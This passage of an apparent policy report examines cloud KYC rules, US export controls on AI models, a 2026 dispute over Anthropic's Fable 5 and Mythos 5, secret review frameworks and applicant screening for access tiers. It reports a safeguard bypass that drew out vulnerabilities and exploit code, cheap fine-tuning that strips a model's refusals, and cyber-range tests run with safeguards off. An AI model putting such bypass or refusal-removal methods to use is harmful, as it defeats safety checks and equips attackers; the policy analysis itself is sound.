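Egan and Heim's threshold is meant to detect dangerous capabilities while they are being developed, so their scheme would not cover a biologist who rents eight chips. The Commerce Department's identification programme would have covered her if she lived abroad. Commerce wanted to identify the holder of every foreign account because a hacker can do a lot of damage from one cheap server.

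Egan and Heim presented their scheme as more precise than existing controls. A ban on selling chips to a country affects every buyer there, but a cloud provider can end one customer's access at any time without affecting others. They acknowledged that the scheme would not address all AI risks. It also depends on the fourth task, since a developer that wants to avoid American reporting requirements can look for a provider in another country.

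### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Commerce took comments on its proposal until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had instructed Commerce to require the reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remains in force, and a presidential notice has since continued the national emergency on which it depends. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity checks, but it would need a new basis for the training reports.

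Congress has worked on a related gap. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for years those companies could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga argued that the law should not let foreign adversaries rent what it forbids them to buy.

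The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of restricted American technology over a network when the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Under the bill, providers would have to check customers' identities only if Commerce wrote rules requiring it. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. In August, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it with the Senate Banking Committee. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

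In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a newer, milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Gottheimer said companies needed legal clarity before they could report customers. The bill may help providers that already suspect misuse, but it gives careless providers no reason to look for it.

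Commerce then acted without waiting for either bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Those already serving them had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

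Chip exporters and data centres must now investigate who owns and controls their customers. This is a form of KYC, but it checks for something different from the 2024 proposal. The licence requirement applies to a Chinese carmaker that rents enough chips, even if its work is harmless, but not to a criminal group with a company registered in Europe. Commerce made one exception based on use, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule concerns data centres abroad, so the American servers that worried officials in 2021 still have no general identity check.

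### Which misuse a cloud provider could notice

Some arithmetic shows how much the size of a job matters. Suppose a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Even with 30,000 chips, it would last more than three months.

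Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes far less computation. A job of 1,000 chip-hours costs $2,000 and uses about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the threshold. A customer could run it on eight chips in a little over five days.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Operations, with chips fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 1,000 | $2,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
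| Running a downloaded model on 8 chips for 30 days | 5,760 | $11,520 | 8.3 × 10²¹ |
| Training on 760 chips for 90 days | 1.6 million | $3.3 million | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Training at the 10²⁶ line | 69 million | $140 million | 10²⁶ |

The third row is included because of the November rule, which applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the rule applies from roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting one service between buildings. At the assumed speed, 760 chips running for a full year would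 perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the older threshold. The November rule therefore covers much less computing capacity than the largest training runs use, but still far more than a fine-tuning job needs.

A provider would know who was spending $140 million, because it would negotiate a contract with the customer and reserve the chips months in advance. The customer could try to split the run among several providers, but chips training one model must exchange data constantly, and slow links between distant data centres would leave them idle much of the time. With a reporting rule at this scale, a government would learn which organisations were building frontier models, including ones that had not announced it.

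Most of the misuse that access tiers aim to prevent costs little to carry out. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of the refusals from Meta's open-weight model with one chip and less than $200. To a cloud provider, that job looks the same as a student project or a company teaching a chatbot about its products. Someone who then runs the altered model to write malware needs only a few chips and can stop whenever they like.

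No threshold on computing power could catch these users without also catching a great many ordinary customers. An identity check with no threshold, such as the one Commerce proposed in 2024, would at least record who opened each account. Providers would turn away people on sanctions lists, and the police would have a lead after an attack. But providers still wouldn't know that an attack was coming, and the check would do little to stop criminals who use other people's accounts. Google's *Threat Horizons* report of November 2021 examined 50 recently compromised accounts on its cloud and found that intruders had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. Thieves who want free computing power for an AI model can break in the same way, and the provider will have verified the account's owner rather than the thief.

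### What bank checks have achieved

Banks have identified their customers for decades, and the results are discouraging at first sight. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that anti-money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Official estimates are higher but still small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize about 0.2% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Europol put the share of criminal profits confiscated in the European Union at 1.1% in 2016.

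Pol's measure may understate what the controls achieve, because it counts money recovered, and a rule that deterred every criminal from using banks would score zero. Nobody knows precisely how much criminal money there is, and Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that the available figures could not show whether the controls worked. Investigators do use the records. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report on the Bank Secrecy Act, more than 72% of their personnel said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This supports keeping records so that police can trace an attack, but it is weaker evidence that identity checks keep criminals out.

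For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and sent thousands of emails to firms that register companies in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth did not ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. A cloud provider that checks a corporate customer relies on the same kind of paperwork. If someone can set up a company without showing who owns it, the provider may check carefully and still verify only a shell company.

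Checks on large training runs should work better than checks on money laundering, because a launderer can break a sum into many small payments and send them through dozens of banks, while a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips in a few places for months. Pol's pessimism therefore applies more to Commerce's broad identification programme than to Egan and Heim's scheme.

Banks' checks on customers have also hurt honest ones. A bank earns little from a small account but risks a large fine if the owner turns out to be a criminal, so it can be cheaper to close the account than to investigate. Bankers call this de-risking. In 2018 the GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts over three years for reasons related to money-laundering risk. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American charities working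 abroad had trouble with banking services, most often delayed transfers.

Cloud providers would face similar incentives. A startup in Lagos or a university laboratory in Jakarta may bring in a few thousand dollars a year, less than it costs to investigate the owners properly. Providers could stop serving some countries, and they would rarely have to explain why. The people they dropped would lose computing power as well as the restricted models. They would then be unable to run open-weight models on rented chips, which is currently their main alternative to the developers' tiers.

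### Would the largest cloud companies benefit?

The usual argument is that compliance has fixed costs. A provider needs lawyers, software and staff to handle doubtful cases whether it has a hundred customers or a million. If these cost $2 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a provider with $40 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $40 billion.

In practice, compliance costs are not entirely fixed. The GAO's 2020 report found that the direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million a year, with small banks spending far less. As a share of operating expenses, though, the costs were about 2% at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. The sample is small, but it supports a moderate version of the claim, that the rules burden small firms more but are not ruinous by themselves.

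Regulation can also change which suppliers customers choose. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that the websites they studied cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week of the European Union's data protection law taking effect in 2018. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Cloud computing is already concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took more than 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

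Some details of the 2024 proposal would have increased the advantage. The exemption for good security favours firms that already have large security teams. The concession for small resellers saves them money but makes them rely on the compliance programme of a supplier that may also be their competitor. A duty to report large training runs would also require Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which develop their own models as well as renting out chips, to collect information about rival developers' plans. They would need strict internal barriers to avoid using it.

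A high threshold removes much of this burden. A provider with a few hundred chips could never host a run of 10²⁶ operations, so it would have almost nothing to do under Egan and Heim's scheme. The costs would fall on the largest firms and on mid-sized companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. These mid-sized companies are the most serious challengers to the big three, so the effect on competition depends mainly on how much each report costs them.

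### Other objections and the replies

Cloud companies have long warned that checks on American providers will send foreign customers to competitors elsewhere. This is a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, which covered American firms and their resellers. It is weaker against the November rule, which depends on the chips a data centre uses, not on who owns it. A data centre in Malaysia with restricted American chips, for example, needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers. The rule does not cover providers that do not depend on American chips.

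The industry's complaints about the November rule are more specific. Morrison Foerster expected companies to comment on the threshold and on how Commerce adds up capacity across sites, and it called some of Commerce's statements about the legality of earlier deals "contestable". Companies had built data centres while official guidance treated renting as outside the export regulations. Commerce can reply that they can continue by applying for licences, which it reviews case by case. But an operator waiting for a decision cannot promise to serve its customers, and some operators will drop those customers rather than wait.

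Privacy advocates object to collecting the data at all. Many people have honest reasons to rent a server anonymously, including journalists who host leaked documents and dissidents who run websites from exile. The 2024 definition of IaaS was also broad enough to include proxy services, which people use to hide their location from hostile governments. Stored identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025, the chat company Discord announced that a breach at a supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

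Governments may also find new uses for identity data once companies collect it. Banks began collecting ownership information on business accounts to expose shell companies. In November 2026, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency proposed changes to the information banks collect, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) lists immigration status among the proposal's subjects.

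Supporters answer that providers can check computing use without reading customers' files. Heim, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already hold useful information for billing and operations, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. With a high threshold, those records would be enough to find the few customers who might be training a frontier model, and nearly everyone else could remain anonymous. But a provider cannot use the same records to distinguish a $200 job that removes a model's refusals from a harmless one. To detect it, the provider would have to inspect the customer's data or software, which is the surveillance the high threshold was meant to avoid.

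## What happened when the US government began choosing who gets access?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided who could use their most capable models. That month the US government began to influence those decisions, first through a voluntary scheme and ten days later through an export order that took two models offline worldwide. By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models to customers whose names officials had seen or approved.

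### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

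The 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, not the release to the public. The order therefore puts the government first, trusted partners second and everyone else last. It doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

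The order also covers defence. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organisations could have met Project Glasswing's test of protecting 100 million people.

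### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It turned off both models for all customers that night.

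Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something the published rules may otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific buyers. The letters let the department act quickly because it doesn't have to publish a rule first. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

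Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

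Both grounds were hard to apply to a chatbot. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. For years it had advised companies that letting someone use software over a network was not an export if no code or technical information was transferred. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to give the department power over such access, but Lutnick wrote his letter as if the department already had it. The military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, yet the licence requirement covered Canada and Britain as well as China.

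One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada who could no longer use Fable. It sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

American export law can apply to people who never leave the United States. If a chip company lets a foreign engineer study restricted designs in its California office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a deemed export, and the company may need a licence for it. Lutnick's letter treated use of a model as a release of technology, so a French student in Boston or a foreign employee of Anthropic would have been receiving an export when they asked Fable a question.

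To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify this in real time. An email address, a bank card or a US IP address doesn't show that someone is American. Government ID is not always enough either, because many foreign residents hold American driving licences. A foreign passport doesn't prove that someone is a foreign person under the export regulations, which don't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, and Anthropic may know only that company's identity.

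The rule also closed off access to Mythos 5, although it had a much smaller and better-known group of users. Anthropic had vetted the organisations in Glasswing but had not checked each employee's citizenship. A large bank or security company probably employs foreign nationals, each of whom would have needed a licence.

The rule was also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British defender lost access to Mythos.

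### How serious was the weakness?

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and belongs to Glasswing. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings before he told any other administration official.

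Officials had good reason to take such a report seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a bypass that worked for every kind of request would have given anyone with a Claude account the hacking skills that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials who have just heard of a bypass can't be sure how many kinds of request it works for, and attackers may also find it while officials investigate.

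Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's warning. He said the order was based on the department's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the technical assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

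Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

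Part of the disagreement arises because Fable's classifiers also block many harmless requests, so a user can bypass a classifier and still get only a harmless answer. Anthropic said Amazon's technique produced only harmless answers. It distinguished the technique from a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

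Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June that asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk.

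On the public evidence, these critics have the better case about this particular weakness, though some of them may have wanted their tools back. They and Anthropic described what the bypass could do, while the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger. A brief emergency pause would be easier to defend than an 18-day worldwide licence requirement, because testing the same requests on other models should not take that long.

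The companies and the government also had no agreed way to measure how bad a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

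If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things.

Members of Congress were more concerned about procedure. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade officials to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies.

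Kessler said at the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. This is a reasonable defence of the military-intelligence ground, because the regulation provides for such letters. It is less convincing for the emerging-technology ground, which comes from the act whose process the lawmakers were asking about.

### A list for Mythos and a request to OpenAI

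Access to the three models changed several times in about three weeks.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | General public | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | Organisations on a government list | No customers | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations | General public | Selected partners |

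On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, which removed the need to check each person's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. The government restored the more dangerous version first because it could name that version's users.

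OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, on the same day. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The Associated Press described the partners, roughly 20 customers whom OpenAI did not name, as approved by the administration. Approving the partners would have let officials keep any customer out, whereas seeing the list would only have given them a chance to object.

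OpenAI complied because it thought a short-term restriction was the best way to reach a general release within weeks, but it objected to making this process the long-term default. It argued that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The government had made a request rather than issued an export order, but refusing would have been risky because the government had effectively shut down a competitor's newest products two weeks earlier.

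OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September, yet OpenAI expected its first partners to have a lead of only days, compared with weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol. The government may have spent longer examining Astra beforehand, as the June order allows. Even so, outsiders could not tell from these two releases how a model's abilities affect who gets it and when.

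### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Axios reported that CAISI and the NSA had judged an earlier set of changes inadequate and that Anthropic had to make further fixes.

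Anthropic also agreed, as a condition of Lutnick's letter, to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered the government early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but Anthropic had limited freedom to refuse because its two newest products were offline during the negotiations.

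From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give anyone Mythos 5, but it restored access only to the US organisations that the government had approved. It said it would coordinate with officials before restoring access for its other partners, including those abroad. The government continued to influence who got access after the legal order ended, and in December it was still helping to review applications for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier.

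### Does the White House choose the partners?

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. CNBC's two sources said that developers had previously made this decision. Quartz (2026), summarising CNBC's reporting, described a new programme called Gold Eagle, under which a central government body would choose the partners for a model's launch. Anthropic and OpenAI would need that body's approval before adding partners, which made it doubtful that they could keep running Glasswing and Daybreak as they had before.

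A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official said, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. This does not directly contradict CNBC's account, since a company could decide when to release a model to the public while the government decided who received it early. The June order already gives officials a part in choosing early-access partners, so the disagreement is about whether a company can overrule them.

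At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. The order's statement about mandatory licensing does not remove those tools. It limits only what that part of the order authorizes, and the export powers come from elsewhere. A developer could lawfully decline to join the voluntary scheme and then receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

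*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description is reasonable, since after what happened in June, developers have a strong incentive to get the government's agreement whether or not the law requires it. Some of Trump's allies also disliked this. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access departed from the administration's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

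Even on the night it shut down Fable, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it used a transparent and fair process set out in law. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a process that could be repeated for future models.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August they went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to CBS News, it was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained so when Conner wrote in mid-October.

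According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the June order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and the trusted partners.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

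A practical argument for leaving out open models is that several of the strongest come from China, and a voluntary American review depends on a company wanting good relations with the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. But the exemption also covers American developers, who might well cooperate. Reviewing their models before release would be especially useful, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

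The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted-partner programme, which offered companies early access, might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but found widespread confusion about the programme. In August it was unclear even whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Anthropic gives applicants to its own programme a list of requirements, but the government had published no such list for trusted partners.

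### Do secret criteria favour the companies already in the room?

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy helps the large companies because they are the ones that have read the rules. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the rules to be published. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

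Knowing the rules makes a release easier to plan. Suppose two companies each intend to launch a closed model in March. The first has seen the framework, so it can prepare the required security measures in the autumn and offer the model for review in January. The second learns in February that officials may want 30 days with the model, followed by an unspecified period for partners. It must delay the launch or go ahead and risk the Commerce Department's response. The first company may also have helped shape the rules by telling officials which requirements it could easily meet.

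A company that stays out of the framework may still face an export order, as Kessler warned, which weakens the reply that nobody has to take part. A better reply is that few small developers build closed models at the frontier, so the framework would rarely apply to them. This reduces the harm to competition among developers, but not among their customers. A security startup may find that a larger rival has a new model weeks before anyone else, and have no way to learn how the rival qualified or what the startup would need to do to join.

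The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. Developers could train a model to score just under a published threshold, and the details might show foreign intelligence agencies what the NSA thinks AI can do. Neither reason applies to a list of admission requirements, a deadline for decisions or a standard confidentiality agreement. The June order already allows officials to publish these while keeping the tests classified.

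Whether to publish the partners' names is a harder question than whether to publish the criteria. A public list would let outsiders see whether large or politically favoured companies were more likely to get access, but it would also let attackers find out which organisations had the most capable hacking tools. The government could reduce this risk by instead publishing the number of applicants and the share it accepted, by size and type of organisation.

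### Developments since September

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. The reason given was that the developers were American. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch, so the change would delay an experienced safety tester as well as a foreign government. Some European lawmakers had already called the US government's power over access a "kill switch".

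In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the June order, arguing that people should not have to accept important AI outputs based on trust in institutions rather than verifiable evidence. Conner asked more basic questions that month, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

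The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, which will let the administration's critics demand documents. The result does not change the June order or the Commerce Department's export powers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Committees could seek the unpublished framework, the list of trusted partners and the technical evidence behind the June letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would normally be next in line to chair it. He complained at the July hearing that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

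Congress could also write the rules itself, and two of the four lawmakers who questioned Lutnick in June were Republicans. A law requiring the government to publish its criteria would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

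## How much misuse do access tiers prevent?

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a test of OpenAI's most capable models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The institute had them try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or "cyber range". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer, failed every time.

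Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, a criminal with unrestricted access to the newer model could attack a hundred networks for about $17,000.

The AI Security Institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the two models' success with April's result, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview averaged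 only about 22 of that attack's 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The December test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours on its systems. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

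The test therefore shows how much harm OpenAI's safeguards and vetting have to prevent. Finding out how much they do prevent is much harder, because criminals turned away by a developer rarely leave a record of the attacks they would have carried out.

### A worked example of screening

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted model and 50 of them plan to misuse it. Suppose also that the developer's check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. These rates are invented because the companies' guides for applicants don't give real ones.

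The check stops 45 malicious applicants and lets in 5. It also turns away about 498 of the 9,950 honest applicants, so about 92% of the people it rejects are honest. Honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more rejections than there are malicious applicants.

The check is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious people from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 of those admitted. But a researcher whom a developer has rejected is probably honest.

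Errors may also affect some honest people more than others. Suppose 2,000 of the honest applicants have no institutional papers, such as a company registration, an industry accreditation or a letter from an employer. The table compares three ways the check might treat them.

| Honest applicants rejected | Malicious users admitted | Honest people rejected | Honest share of all rejections | Share of wrongly rejected people who lack papers |
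|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of everyone | 5 | 498 | 92% | 20% |
| 20% of those without papers, 5% of the rest | 5 | 798 | 95% | 50% |
| 20% of those without papers, 1.2% of the rest | 5 | 498 | 92% | 80% |

If the developer becomes stricter only with people who lack papers, it rejects 300 more honest applicants and, on these assumptions, stops no more criminals. If it also becomes more lenient with everyone else, the overall error rate returns to 5%, but people without papers now make up four-fifths of those it wrongly rejects. A developer that published only its overall error rate would hide this disparity.

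The 90% success rate can hide a similar difference among the malicious applicants. Of the 50, perhaps 40 are amateurs with crude forgeries and 10 work for a foreign intelligence service that can set up a real company with real employees. A check that stopped every amateur and half of the professionals would still stop 90% of the malicious applicants, but the five who got in would be among the most dangerous.

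Anthropic also lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which changes the result. If everyone could apply three times and each decision were independent, only about one honest applicant would fail all three times, but about 14 malicious ones would get in instead of 5. In practice the decisions are not independent. An honest researcher who lacks papers will probably still lack them a week later, while a criminal can learn from each rejection which document to forge.

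### How well the public tier's safeguards held up

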